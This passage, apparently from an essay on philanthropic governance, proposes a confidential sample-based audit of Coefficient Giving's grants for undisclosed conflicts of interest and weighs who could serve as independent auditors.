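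An independent audit could go further without making sensitive details public. Auditors would confidentially read the internal files for a random sample of grants. They could check whether staff had disclosed their ties, whether anyone had argued against the grant and whether someone with a conflict of interest had made the decision. For a fund with 480 grants, they might sample 24, or 5%. If one grant in ten had an undisclosed conflict, the sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would be 21%, so a small audit would be much more reliable at detecting widespread problems than isolated ones.

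Suitable auditors would be hard to find. GiveWell has already exchanged samples of grants with Coefficient Giving to compare their estimates, but it receives much of its funding from Coefficient Giving, and its chief executive sits on Coefficient Giving's board. Many AI safety researchers are Coefficient Giving grantees. An auditor from outside the field would be more independent but might struggle to judge whether an unusual idea is good. The foundation could use two auditors, with an outsider checking conflicts of interest and approvals and a specialist it doesn't fund assessing the research. It would have to pay them a fixed fee in advance and let them publish their conclusions whatever they found.
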